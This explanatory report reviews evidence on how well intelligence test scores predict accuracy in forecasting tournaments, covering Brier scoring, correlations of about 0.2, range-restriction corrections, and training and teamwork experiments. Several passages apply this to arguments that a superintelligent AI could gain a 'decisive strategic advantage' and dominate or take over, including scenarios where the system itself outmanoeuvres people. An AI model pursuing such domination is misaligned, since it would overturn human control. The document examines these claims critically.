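# Does general intelligence predict forecasting skill, and what follows for claims of AI strategic advantage?

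## How forecasting skill and intelligence are measured, and why strategy comes into it

Forecasting skill is the ability to give more accurate probabilities for future events than other people do, over enough questions to rule out luck. Psychologists study it in tournaments where many people estimate the probability of the same event, such as North Korea testing a nuclear device before April, and the organisers score the estimates once the date has passed. In a tournament that began in 2011, the volunteers also took intelligence tests, so researchers could measure how closely intelligence and forecasting skill are correlated.

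The answer matters outside psychology because some writers on AI hold that a system far more intelligent than people would also see further ahead, and that whoever controlled it (possibly the system itself) could then outmanoeuvre everyone else. Much of that argument is speculation about machines that do not exist yet, but data exist on one part of it, the link between intelligence and foresight, at least in humans.

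### The tournament of 2011 to 2015

Most political predictions are too vague to score. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) notes that "might happen" can mean a 10% chance or a 90% one. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from 1961, when the US joint chiefs of staff thought the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had roughly a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", and he allegedly took this to mean better odds than they intended.

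In a 2005 book, the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported about 29,000 numerical predictions from 284 specialists, who had trouble outperforming even simple statistical models. But he had promised them anonymity, and they had nothing to win or lose by their accuracy. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a competition in which five university teams tried to produce the most accurate probabilities for more than 500 events. IARPA chose the questions, and each team recruited its own forecasters and decided how to combine their answers.

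The Good Judgment Project, a team that Tetlock and Barbara Mellers built around thousands of volunteers, won every year. Tetlock and colleagues report that its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. That figure describes a crowd's forecasts combined by an algorithm, but individual forecasters matter more for understanding the role of intelligence. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) gives the fullest account of them. It covers 743 people who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 predictions each. Together they made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and forecasters could revise their numbers until a question closed.

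### Scoring a probability

IARPA used the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the probability given to each possible outcome and the result, counted as 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance of happening and a 25% chance of not happening, and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125, on a scale from 0 to 2. Other researchers count only the first term, which gives 0.0625 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a yes-or-no question, IARPA's version is always twice the other.

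| Probability given to the event | Score if it happens: 0–2 scale (0–1 scale) | Score if it does not: 0–2 scale (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 (0.25) | 0.50 (0.25) |
| 75% | 0.125 (0.0625) | 1.125 (0.5625) |
| 95% | 0.005 (0.0025) | 1.805 (0.9025) |

The two versions are easy to mix up, even for specialists. Mellers and colleagues (2019) write out the two-term sum for a forecaster who gave Bashar al-Assad a 60% chance of staying in power, but they give the result as 0.16, which is the one-term value. The correct sum is 0.32. It helps to check which version each study uses before comparing their Brier scores.

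Forecasters cannot expect to improve their scores under this rule by reporting probabilities they don't believe. If someone believes the chance of an event is *p* but reports *q*, the expected score on the 0–1 scale is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, and the second does not depend on *q*. When *p* is the best estimate anyone could make from the information available at the time, the second term is irreducible uncertainty, which is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and 0.09 for one with a 90% chance.

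Calibration is a narrower standard. A forecaster is well calibrated if events rated at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Tetlock and colleagues cite a finding that Good Judgment forecasters showed very little overconfidence, at a level comparable to that of weather forecasters. But calibration alone is easy to achieve. If 30% of all questions resolve as "yes", a person who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but useless as a forecaster, with a Brier score of 0.42 on the 0–2 scale. Suppose another person rates a quarter of the same questions at 90% and the rest at 10%, and the events happen at those rates. This person is just as well calibrated but scores 0.18. The scores differ because the Brier score also depends on how well a forecaster separates the events that happen from those that do not.

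Raw Brier scores can mislead in a tournament where people choose their questions. Volunteers needed 25 answers to qualify for payment and attempted 121 on average, so someone who stuck to near-certainties could score well without much skill. Mellers and colleagues therefore standardised the scores within each question, measuring how many standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) each person's score lay from that question's average. Suppose the average on a hard question is 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.40. A forecaster who scores 0.50 gets −1, which is one standard deviation better than average. On an easy question where the average is 0.10, a score of 0.10 gets only 0. Standardising makes people comparable, but it drops all information about how predictable the events were, so someone will rank first even if everyone is guessing.

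### Whether there is any skill to explain

Sceptics had argued that political events are so unpredictable that a good forecasting record only means a person's preconceptions happened to match what occurred. If they were right, there would be no skill to measure, and people who did well on some questions would do no better than others on the rest.

The tournament data contradict this. Mellers and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88 for the standardised scores. Alpha measures how consistently a set of items ranks the same people, and it would be near zero if luck decided everything. As a more direct check, they picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when forecasters had attempted about 15 each. Over the remaining questions, which spanned most of two years, the two groups differed by an average of 0.54 standard deviations.

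Forecasters' results can be consistent over many questions even when each result is very noisy. Alpha rises with the number of questions, and with somewhere between 121 and 199 of them, an alpha of 0.88 implies that results on two questions correlate at only about 0.05 on average. Showing skill therefore takes dozens of forecasts, and one brilliant forecast is almost worthless as evidence.

The average raw score was 0.30 on the 0–2 scale. Spreading probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53 (slightly above the 0.50 for a yes-or-no question, since some questions had three or more options). A forecaster who gave 61% to the correct side of every yes-or-no question would also score about 0.30. The average was therefore clearly better than an even spread, but far from perfect. An even spread is also easy to beat, because anyone who knows that most things stay as they are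 for the next three months can do better.

Factors other than stable talent can also make a record stable, and they contribute to the 0.88. The project had assigned some volunteers to training or to teams, and many kept the same conditions in the second year. Others worked harder throughout.

The tournament is best known for its superforecasters. At the end of each year, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams, with five teams of twelve in the second year. Mellers and colleagues (2019) report that superforecasters stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions, year after year, although some of the experts the organisers consulted had expected them to fall back towards the average, as lucky winners do. This is an imperfect test of skill against luck, because the chosen forecasters received a flattering title and excellent teammates at the same time. Tetlock and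 colleagues grant that they do not know how well the same people would have done without the label.

### What intelligence tests measure

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even very different ones. The psychologist Charles Spearman discovered this in 1904 and named the common factor behind the scores *g*, for general intelligence. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes a reanalysis of more than 400 data sets that found positive correlations in all of them. A general component accounted for around 40% of the differences in people's scores. Two quite different sets of tests also rank people in much the same order on *g*.

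*g* is a statistical summary of a pattern in test scores, and nobody has shown that one thing in the brain produces it. Deary and colleagues mention an old theory by Godfrey Thomson that accounts for the same positive correlations without a general factor.

Psychologists distinguish two broad abilities below *g*. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about problems for which previous learning provides no answer. Testers often measure it with Raven's matrices, in which a person works out the rule behind a set of abstract patterns. Crystallized intelligence, as *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* defines it, is the ability to understand and use knowledge that comes from experience and education. Crystallized abilities such as vocabulary and general knowledge hold up fairly well into old age, while scores on abstract reasoning fall from young or middle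 adulthood onwards.

The tournament volunteers took tests of both reasoning and knowledge. The reasoning tests were a short form of Raven's matrices, a few numeracy problems, and the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses questions that people tend to answer quickly and wrongly. In one item from an extended version, test-takers are told that all flowers have petals and that roses have petals, and must judge whether it follows that roses are flowers. It does not, because things other than flowers could also have petals. The knowledge tests were true-or-false quizzes on current affairs, including topics such as the border dispute between Armenia and Azerbaijan. These quizzes cover only a narrow part of crystallized intelligence, and scores on them probably reflect interest in the news as much as ability.

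### How to read a correlation of 0.2

Studies of forecasting and intelligence mostly report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, and many are around 0.2. (Correlations with Brier scores usually carry a minus sign, because a lower score means a better forecaster.) People usually interpret a correlation of 0.2 by squaring it, which gives 0.04, and concluding that intelligence explains only 4% of the variance in accuracy.

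Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, call the practice of squaring correlations "actively misleading". Their example is a game in which a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps each coin that lands heads. The payoff correlates at 0.45 with the nickel and at 0.89 with the dime. Squaring turns these into 20% and 80%, as if the dime mattered four times as much, when it is worth only twice as much. They prefer to compare an effect with familiar ones. The effect of ibuprofen and similar drugs on pain is equivalent to a correlation of 0.14, and the tendency of men to weigh more than women is equivalent to one of 0.26. The average published effect in social and personality psychology is about 0.2, which they label "medium".

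Small correlations can matter a lot across a population. Deary and colleagues note that childhood test scores correlate with later mortality at only 0.15 to 0.2, but that each standard deviation increase in intelligence is associated with a 20–25% lower risk of death.

The same correlation of 0.2 is much less useful for picking out individuals. Wuensch (2015), in the teaching note *CL*, converts correlations into probabilities. At 0.2, if one of two people scores higher on the first measure, the chance that the same person also scores higher on the second is 56%, compared with 50% by chance. Funder and Ozer describe a display that would turn the same 0.2 into 60 successes per hundred in one group and 40 in the other, but it suits yes-or-no variables such as treatment and recovery, so the 56% is the better guide for continuous scores. If scores are normally distributed, someone two standard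 deviations above the mean on the intelligence test, roughly the top 2%, would be expected to forecast 0.4 standard deviations above average, at about the 66th percentile. The test would therefore help an employer hiring many forecasters, but it is a weak guide to how well a single applicant will forecast.

### Why strategy comes into it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the definition as a level of "technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. Domination may also be harder than destruction,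 because the holder has to be safe from attack afterwards. The idea has since entered policy debate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, where he finds it plausible that a lead of only months in AI could be decisive.

Bostrom lists several "cognitive superpowers" that a superintelligence would have, and *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) includes strategic planning and forecasting in its summary of them. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his book, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

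The argument for AI strategic advantage is that a system much more intelligent than people would be much better at predicting events, including its opponents' reactions. It could therefore choose plans that succeed where human plans fail. If its lead were large enough, the system or whoever controlled it would have a decisive strategic advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a more usual route to that end, in which AI automates most labour, speeds up technology and so produces military superiority, with better decision-making as one contribution among several. A weak link between intelligence and foresight would leave that route open, but it would remove the grounds for assuming that an intelligent system will also master strategy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats strategic competence, the ability to anticipate and adapt to others who respond, as separate from the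 ability to solve technical problems, and asks anyone who proposes a takeover scenario to explain why the system would have it.

A further difficulty is that "intelligence" in the tournament studies means *g* or tests related to it, and *g* describes how people differ from one another, based on correlations in a particular group of test-takers. It does not apply to every comparison even among humans. *Binet's Error* argues that the differences between individuals and the growth of ability as a child develops depend on different mechanisms. To learn whether pigeons have a general factor, researchers had to test pigeons, and *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* notes that the choice of tasks and the make-up of the sample affect what such an analysis finds. AI systems also need to be tested directly. Their abilities may come in quite different proportions from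 ours, as *Superintelligence 8* notes, so a machine that excels at Raven's matrices need not have the other strengths that usually accompany a high score in a person. A correlation of 0.2 among well-educated volunteers also doesn't show how fast accuracy would keep rising for a system beyond the top of the human range.

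## Correlational studies: how well test scores predict accuracy

The correlation of roughly 0.2 between intelligence and forecasting skill comes mainly from the 743 Good Judgment forecasters whom Mellers and colleagues followed for two years. The project recruited them through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. They needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of tests to join. Most were American (76%) and male (83%), their average age was 36, and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training.

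They also scored unusually well on the tests, so the study mostly compares high scorers with other high scorers. They averaged 8.56 on a 12-item version of Raven's matrices, compared with 7.07 for first-year students at the University of Toronto. They averaged 2.10 on the three original items of the Cognitive Reflection Test, close to the 2.18 of students at MIT.

The first season ran from September 2011 to April 2012 and the second from June 2012 to April 2013. About 1,600 people began the first and 943 began the second. Forecasters received $150 for the first season and $250 for the second regardless of accuracy, though the best appeared on a leaderboard. The analysis leaves out the superforecasters, who worked under different conditions in the second year, but including them did not change the results.

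### Results for each test

In the table, a positive correlation means that people with higher test scores tended to forecast more accurately. Reliability is Cronbach's alpha, the measure of consistency that was 0.88 for the Brier scores. The last column gives the estimated correlation if neither the test scores nor the accuracy scores contained random error.

| Test | Items | Reliability | Correlation with accuracy | Corrected for unreliability |
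|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | 12 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 3 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test, extension | 4 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Numeracy | 3 | 0.11 | 0.09 | – |
| Political knowledge, first year | 35 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Political knowledge, second year | 50 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 7 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
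| Need for closure | 11 | 0.55 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Hedgehog rather than fox | 1 | – | −0.09 | – |

Mellers and colleagues combined the reasoning tests into a single intelligence factor, which correlated with accuracy at 0.22, no better than Raven's matrices alone. The numeracy items were too easy to show differences in ability, since 86% to 93% of forecasters got each one right.

The two knowledge quizzes, also combined into one factor, correlate with accuracy at 0.22 as well. A much higher figure for knowledge, 0.59, is in circulation because the paper's text mistakenly gives it as the correlation between the quizzes and accuracy. In the paper's table of correlations, 0.59 is the correlation between the two quizzes, and neither quiz correlates with accuracy above 0.20.

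Knowledge and reasoning were almost unrelated in this group. Raven's scores correlated with the two quizzes at only 0.05 and 0.08, although mental tests normally all correlate with one another. The narrow range of ability probably explains some of this, and an interest in the news probably explains some of the rest. Because knowledge and reasoning were nearly unrelated, each adds to what the other predicts. Two unrelated predictors that each correlate with accuracy at 0.22 should together reach √(0.22² + 0.22²) = 0.31, which is what Mellers and colleagues found when they used intelligence, knowledge and open-minded thinking together. Open-minded thinking therefore added almost nothing to the other two. Intelligence and knowledge both kept most of their predictive value when the researchers controlled for training and teamwork.

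Three measures of thinking style were self-reported. The questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking asked how far participants agreed with statements about weighing evidence against their own views, and the average answer was high, at 5.91 on a scale of 1 to 7. Another measured need for closure, which is the wish to reach a conclusion quickly. The last was a single question based on an essay by Isaiah Berlin, in which the hedgehog knows one big thing and the fox knows many small ones. Only the correlation for open-minded thinking was statistically significant, but it was almost the same size as the correlation for hedgehogs, so the study gives little reason to believe in one and dismiss the other.

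### Why the link with Raven's matrices weakened

The correlation between Raven's scores and accuracy was 0.22 on the first 50 questions and 0.10 on the last 50. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in a hundred, and comparing the first and last 30 or 40 questions gave similar results. (The figure for all 199 questions, 0.23, is higher than at either end because averaging over more questions removes noise.)

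Mellers and colleagues planned this comparison to test two views of expertise. One is that outstanding performers, such as chess grandmasters, have exceptional mental ability. If so, intelligence should matter as much at the end of a tournament as at the beginning. The other view is that intelligence stops mattering above a moderately high threshold, and performance then depends on practice. The researchers lean towards this second view and suggest that practice makes people's performance more similar, at least among those who start out above average.

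This is plausible because a newcomer has to work out how to approach each kind of question. For a question about whether oil will reach a certain price, this means checking how far the current price is from the target and how often it has moved that far in the time available. Someone good at abstract puzzles may see this at once, while others learn it after a few dozen questions, helped by the scores they receive when each question closes.

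But nobody assigned people to practise more or less, and other things changed between the two periods. After the first year, the project dropped some experimental conditions and moved their members, some into teams where a weaker reasoner could borrow a stronger one's arguments. The questions also changed, and reasoning may have helped less on the later ones. The most able people may also have got bored first. A cleaner test would give newcomers and veterans the same questions at the same time.

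Practice may have narrowed the differences in accuracy between forecasters, but it did not eliminate them. The early leaders stayed ahead for the rest of the two years, even as Raven's scores became less predictive of accuracy.

### How much the raw figure understates intelligence

Random measurement error pulls a correlation towards zero because it adds variation that the two measures don't share. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For Raven's matrices, this gives 0.23 ÷ √(0.71 × 0.88) = 0.29.

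The correction assumes that errors on the test are random and unrelated to errors in the forecasts, and that alpha is the right measure of reliability. Alpha measures how consistent the items on a test are with each other, but it doesn't capture the effect of having a bad day, so the true reliability of a single sitting may be lower than 0.71 and the corrected correlation higher than 0.29. The method is unreliable for very poor tests. It would more than triple the correlation for the numeracy items, to 0.29, even though there were only three of them and nearly everyone answered them correctly.

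The corrected correlation is also no use for selecting people. It applies to a perfect test and an unlimited number of forecasting questions. For an employer who has only the 12-item test, the correlation is still 0.23.

The narrow range of ability among the volunteers is probably the bigger problem. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, give the example of a tournament that only admits people with IQs above 140. IQ would probably correlate weakly with accuracy in such a tournament, however much it matters in the general population. If *r* is the correlation in the sample and *k* is the spread of scores in the population divided by the spread in the sample, the standard correction is

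*R* = *rk* ÷ √(1 + *r*²(*k*² − 1)).

Suppose, for illustration, that *k* is 1.5. On the IQ scale, the volunteers would then have a standard deviation of 10 points, compared with 15 for the population. The correlation of 0.23 would become 0.345 ÷ √1.066, or about 0.33. With a *k* of 1.2 it would be 0.27, and with a *k* of 2 it would be 0.43. Atanasov and Himmelstein point out that organisers often lack the information needed for this adjustment, because nobody has established how the general population scores on some of the tests.

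The formula assumes that the relationship is linear across the whole population, that accuracy varies equally around that line at every level of ability, and that people were selected for the sample by their test scores. The last assumption is doubtful here. The project required a degree, but the volunteers otherwise selected themselves, presumably because they liked following world events. If people with lower scores joined only when they were exceptionally keen, the corrected correlation is still too low.

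Making both corrections, again with a *k* of 1.5, gives a correlation of about 0.42. With a correlation of 0.23, the person with the higher test score is the better forecaster in about 57% of pairs, compared with 64% at 0.42. Even on generous assumptions, intelligence leaves most of the differences between forecasters unexplained.

### Samples with a wider range of ability

If the volunteers' narrow range of scores hides part of the link, studies of less selected people should find a stronger one. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) provides a partial check, because two very different groups took similar tests. Both groups competed in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which IARPA launched in 2017 to find ways of combining human judgement with statistical models.

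The volunteers in the first season, in 2018, were unpaid, unlike the Good Judgment forecasters. Of the 1,939 people who took the tests, only 326 went on to make five or more forecasts, on 188 questions. Their intelligence scores correlated with accuracy at 0.20 to 0.22, depending on how the researchers scored accuracy, which is very close to the earlier result. But the two studies differ on which test measures the relevant part of intelligence. Here, the Cognitive Reflection Test was the best predictor of the intelligence tests, and a matrix test much like Raven's was the worst (0.10 to 0.15). Open-minded thinking predicted accuracy better than in the earlier study, at 0.15 to 0.20, and political knowledge predicted it less well, at about 0.10.

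For the second season, in 2019, the organisers paid 547 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Only 11% of them had a bachelor's degree, which every Good Judgment forecaster had needed in order to enter. Two of the intelligence tests were used in both seasons:

| Test | Volunteers, 2018 | Paid workers, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Completing number series | 0.15–0.18 | 0.30 |
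| Berlin Numeracy (statistics and probability) | 0.15–0.16 | 0.23–0.28 |

The correlations are clearly higher among the paid workers, as we would expect if those workers differed more in ability than the volunteers did, but there are other possible reasons. The paid workers answered an average of 55 questions each, compared with 14 for the volunteers, so their accuracy scores contained less noise. This can explain only a small part of the difference. Judging by how well the first and second halves of each season agreed, it would raise a correlation of 0.15 to less than 0.20. The paid workers also had to make at least five forecasts in every session, while volunteers could make as many or as few as they liked. Differences in effort among the volunteers may therefore have hidden some of their differences in ability.

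Open-minded thinking did not correlate with accuracy among the paid workers (0.00 to 0.04). This is very weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the workers answered the questionnaire so inconsistently that its reliability was only 0.24.

In *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations*, Dawson (2025) studied a quite different task in a much wider range of people, using a representative panel of people over 50 in England. Interviewers asked 3,946 of them, up to nine times between 2002 and 2019, how likely they were to live to a given age, such as 75 or 85. Dawson compared the answers with official life tables, after allowing for each person's health, habits and the ages their parents had reached.

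People with higher IQs gave estimates much closer to the tables. According to ScienceBlog's *Higher IQ Predicts Better Life Decisions*, the predicted error was 26.37 percentage points for people two standard deviations below the average IQ and 12.13 for people two standard deviations above it. According to *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan* (Dolan, 2025), Dawson had expected people with lower IQs to be too optimistic, but they erred in both directions. Their answers also varied more from one interview to the next.

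Dawson went beyond correlation by using Mendelian randomisation, a method based on genetic data. Chance determines which variants a child inherits from its parents, so IQ differences that stem from those variants should be less tied to upbringing and schooling than differences in test scores are. People whose genes predict a higher IQ also made smaller errors, which suggests that intelligence itself improves the estimates. This inference requires that the variants affect the estimates only through intelligence, which is hard to guarantee.

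The gap between 26 and 12 points seems to come from the genetic analysis, which implies that errors shrink by about 18% with each standard deviation of IQ. When Dawson used people's actual test scores, most versions of the analysis gave a figure nearer 10%. At that rate, errors at the bottom of the IQ range would be about one and a half times those at the top, instead of more than double. The genetic estimate may be larger because it avoids measurement error in the tests, or because the genetic variants also affect accuracy through something other than intelligence.

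A bigger uncertainty is how much this task resembles forecasting world events. The University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* (2025) confirms that accuracy was measured against the life table, not against whether people actually died. A man who lowered his estimate because he knew of a serious health problem would therefore count as less accurate. Doing well mostly means roughly knowing a published statistic and applying it to oneself. No such table exists for the fall of a government, and forecasters in a tournament also have to keep up with the news for months. Dawson told Dolan that he saw no reason why the result would not hold for other tasks, but added, "I have no evidence for this."

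### Better predictors than intelligence tests

A forecaster's own record soon becomes more informative than any test. Himmelstein and colleagues found that past performance predicted accuracy better than the tests did after only 20 questions had closed. On held-out questions, the tests and questionnaires alone correlated with accuracy at 0.22 in the first season and 0.21 in the second. Past accuracy correlated at 0.41 and 0.55 with the best method, which accounted for how forecasting gets easier as the deadline approaches. Adding the test scores to the past record did not improve the predictions in either season.

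Intelligence may still matter, since a forecaster's good record reflects whatever intelligence contributed to it. But the record must also reflect much that the tests don't measure.

Weak predictors of individual skill can still improve a crowd's forecast. In the first season, a plain average of everyone's probabilities had a Brier score of 0.271 on the 0–2 scale. When Himmelstein and colleagues gave more weight to people who had done well on the tests and questionnaires, the score fell to 0.239, almost the same as the 0.238 they got by weighting people by past accuracy. The gains were much smaller in the second season, when the plain average scored 0.339, weighting by tests and questionnaires scored 0.331, and weighting by past accuracy scored 0.324.

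Atanasov and Himmelstein tried to compare every known way of identifying good forecasters without waiting for results. They collected 89 correlations with forecasting accuracy from 16 papers, and the median was 0.20 among measures that did not use past accuracy. Correlations for fluid intelligence tests were mostly between 0.15 and 0.30, the strongest and most consistent of any psychological measure.

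Because the papers differed so much in their methods, the reviewers also ran their own analysis of 515 Good Judgment forecasters who had worked alone. A composite of four intelligence tests correlated with accuracy at 0.27, and the two tests that are free to use correlated at 0.28 on their own. Political knowledge and open-minded thinking each correlated at 0.10. Neither an advanced degree nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. Forecasters who described themselves as conscientious were slightly less accurate.

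Atanasov and Himmelstein also found no significant advantage for foxes. The idea that foxes forecast better goes back to Tetlock's 2005 study of experts, in which fox-like thinking had a correlation of 0.35 with calibration, and it has since become popular wisdom. Atanasov and Himmelstein suspect the measure no longer works well because people who have heard of the finding know which answers make them look good. They say it may still work for experts, whose situation differs from that of volunteers in an open tournament.

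The best predictor available before any event had occurred was how close a person's first forecast came to the crowd average, which correlated at 0.52 with accuracy on other questions. Intelligence added almost nothing once the analysis included this measure and some measures of how people revised their forecasts. But intelligence may still improve accuracy by helping people make sensible first estimates. If so, it would add little to a model that already includes those estimates.

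Researchers have since tried to build tests specifically for forecasters. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) developed tests that adjust to the person taking them, so that organisers don't have to wait months for events to resolve. Several of the same researchers created a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in accuracy, according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, or more than 60%, according to a newsletter article with the same title.

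These figures are far above anything in the older studies. Explaining 75% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.87, but in Atanasov and Himmelstein's data, two random halves of a forecaster's own record correlate at only 0.74. The 75% therefore probably refers to variance in underlying skill, with the noise of individual questions removed, and is not comparable with a raw correlation of 0.23. A test designed to predict forecasting can also measure things that general intelligence tests leave out, so its success would show that forecasting skill can be measured within an hour, but not that the skill is mostly intelligence.

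### Scores far above the human range

None of these studies includes anyone who could stand in for a superhuman intelligence, and the tests could not have distinguished such a person from someone who was very able. A perfect score on the short Raven's test, 12 out of 12, is only 1.4 standard deviations above the forecasters' average, and a perfect score on the three-item Cognitive Reflection Test is less than one standard deviation above their average.

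A correlation also gives only the average slope of a relationship. Atanasov and Himmelstein acknowledge that their figures cannot show whether a measure is better at separating forecasters near the bottom of the range or near the top. The same correlation could arise if intelligence improved accuracy steadily across the whole range, or if it mainly prevented elementary mistakes and made no difference beyond that.

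If the linear relationship held far outside the sample, a correlation of 0.23 would imply that someone ten standard deviations above average on Raven's matrices would be 2.3 standard deviations more accurate than the average forecaster. That is only slightly better than the most accurate of the 743 volunteers, who was about 2.0 standard deviations better than average. This extrapolation isn't a reliable forecast about AI. A mind so far outside the sample might use methods that no volunteer could, in which case the estimate would be much too pessimistic. It could also be too optimistic, because a Brier score can't fall below zero, which limits how much accuracy can improve.

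## Randomised experiments: training and teamwork

People who score well on intelligence tests may forecast better because they are intelligent, or because they read more news or take the tournament more seriously. A correlation alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. The Good Judgment Project decided at random who received a short lesson in forecasting and who worked in a team, so it could test whether either one improved accuracy. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the results for the first two seasons.

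### Who received what

In the first season, the project assigned 1,593 volunteers to nine conditions, with about 177 people in each. The conditions paired each of three training options (probability training, scenario training or none) with each of three ways of working (alone, alone but shown the distribution of other people's forecasts, or in a team). This let the researchers estimate the effects of training and way of working separately. The paper leaves out another 653 people, who traded in prediction markets.

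For the second season, the project kept only what had worked best. Forecasters had probability training or none, and worked alone or in a team, with just over 200 people in each of the four combinations. Returning forecasters stayed in their old condition if it still existed, and the project reassigned the rest at random. Some people in the new "untrained" groups had therefore taken scenario training the year before, which probably makes training look a little less effective than it was.

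### What the training taught

Probability training took about 45 minutes, including comprehension questions. It taught forecasters to look first for a comparison class, meaning a set of similar cases, and to start from how often the event had happened in it. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the belief before the 2003 war that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 26 of 194 countries (13%) had nuclear, biological or chemical weapons at the time, as did 3 of 18 in the Middle East (17%). Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, so a higher figure was reasonable, but a forecaster who started at 17% would have needed strong evidence to become almost certain. The intelligence assessments contain no discussion of such a starting point.

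Forecasters also learned to average estimates from polls, models and experts when these differed, and to extend past trends when predicting quantities such as prices. The module also covered biases to avoid, including overconfidence and looking only for evidence that supports one's view.

Scenario training instead encouraged people to imagine more possible futures, question their assumptions, draw decision trees, and check that the probabilities of competing outcomes did not add up to more than 100%. Chang and colleagues describe it as very similar to the training intelligence analysts already received.

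### How the teams worked

Teams had up to 25 members in the first season and up to 15 in the second. Members used a website to share news, explain their forecasts and criticise each other's reasoning. Each person still entered their own probabilities, and the team's score was the median of its members' scores.

There were good reasons to expect teamwork to fail. People working alone are more likely to make independent errors that cancel out in an average, while groups can talk themselves into a shared mistake. In *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018) suggest that the design protected the teams from this. The teams had no appointed leaders, most members kept to usernames, and members could see how accurate each teammate had been, so influence could go to those with good records.

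The project also taught team members how to run a good discussion and ranked the teams against each other. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of conversation, instruction and competition.

### Results of the first two seasons

Training and teamwork each improved accuracy in both seasons. The effect sizes here are in standard deviations of forecasters' accuracy, converted from the published test statistics. In the first season, scenario training raised accuracy by about 0.20 compared with no training, and probability training raised it by about 0.14 more than scenario training did. Seeing the distribution of other people's forecasts raised accuracy by about 0.35 compared with working alone, and being in a team raised it by a further 0.34. Forecasters who saw the crowd's forecasts but didn't talk to anyone therefore got about half of the team advantage.

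The table shows average Brier scores from the second season, on the 0–2 scale, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Elite team | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

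Among untrained forecasters, teams had scores 17% lower than individuals in the first week and 38% lower in the last. This widening gap may be why estimates of the team advantage vary so much. Tetlock and colleagues put it at roughly 10%, while *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) quotes 23%.

The benefits of training and teamwork did not simply add together. Untrained people working alone did much worse than everyone else in the second season, and training made no visible difference to teams in the first or last week of a question. Perhaps untrained members picked up the same habits from their teammates.

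Better methods can also make a forecaster more wrong about a surprise. One question, opened in September 2011, asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the historical rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without such a death. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question and untrained individuals 1.31, equivalent to steady forecasts of about 15% and 19%. Lowering the estimate as time ran out was still the right policy, and it would have improved their scores in most such cases.

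### Four seasons of training

Chang and colleagues followed the training experiment through all four seasons. The project merged the two modules after the first season and later added advice on politics, such as identifying the main players and learning the rules of institutions, but the lesson never took more than an hour. The last column below comes from each group's mean and standard deviation in the paper. For the first season, the trained group is the one that received probability training.

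| Season | Untrained people | Trained people | Reduction in Brier score | Advantage in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 152 | 119 | 10% | 0.46 |
| 2012–13 | 194 | 205 | 12% | 0.60 |
| 2013–14 | 116 | 97 | 6% | 0.33 |
| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 7% | 0.28 |
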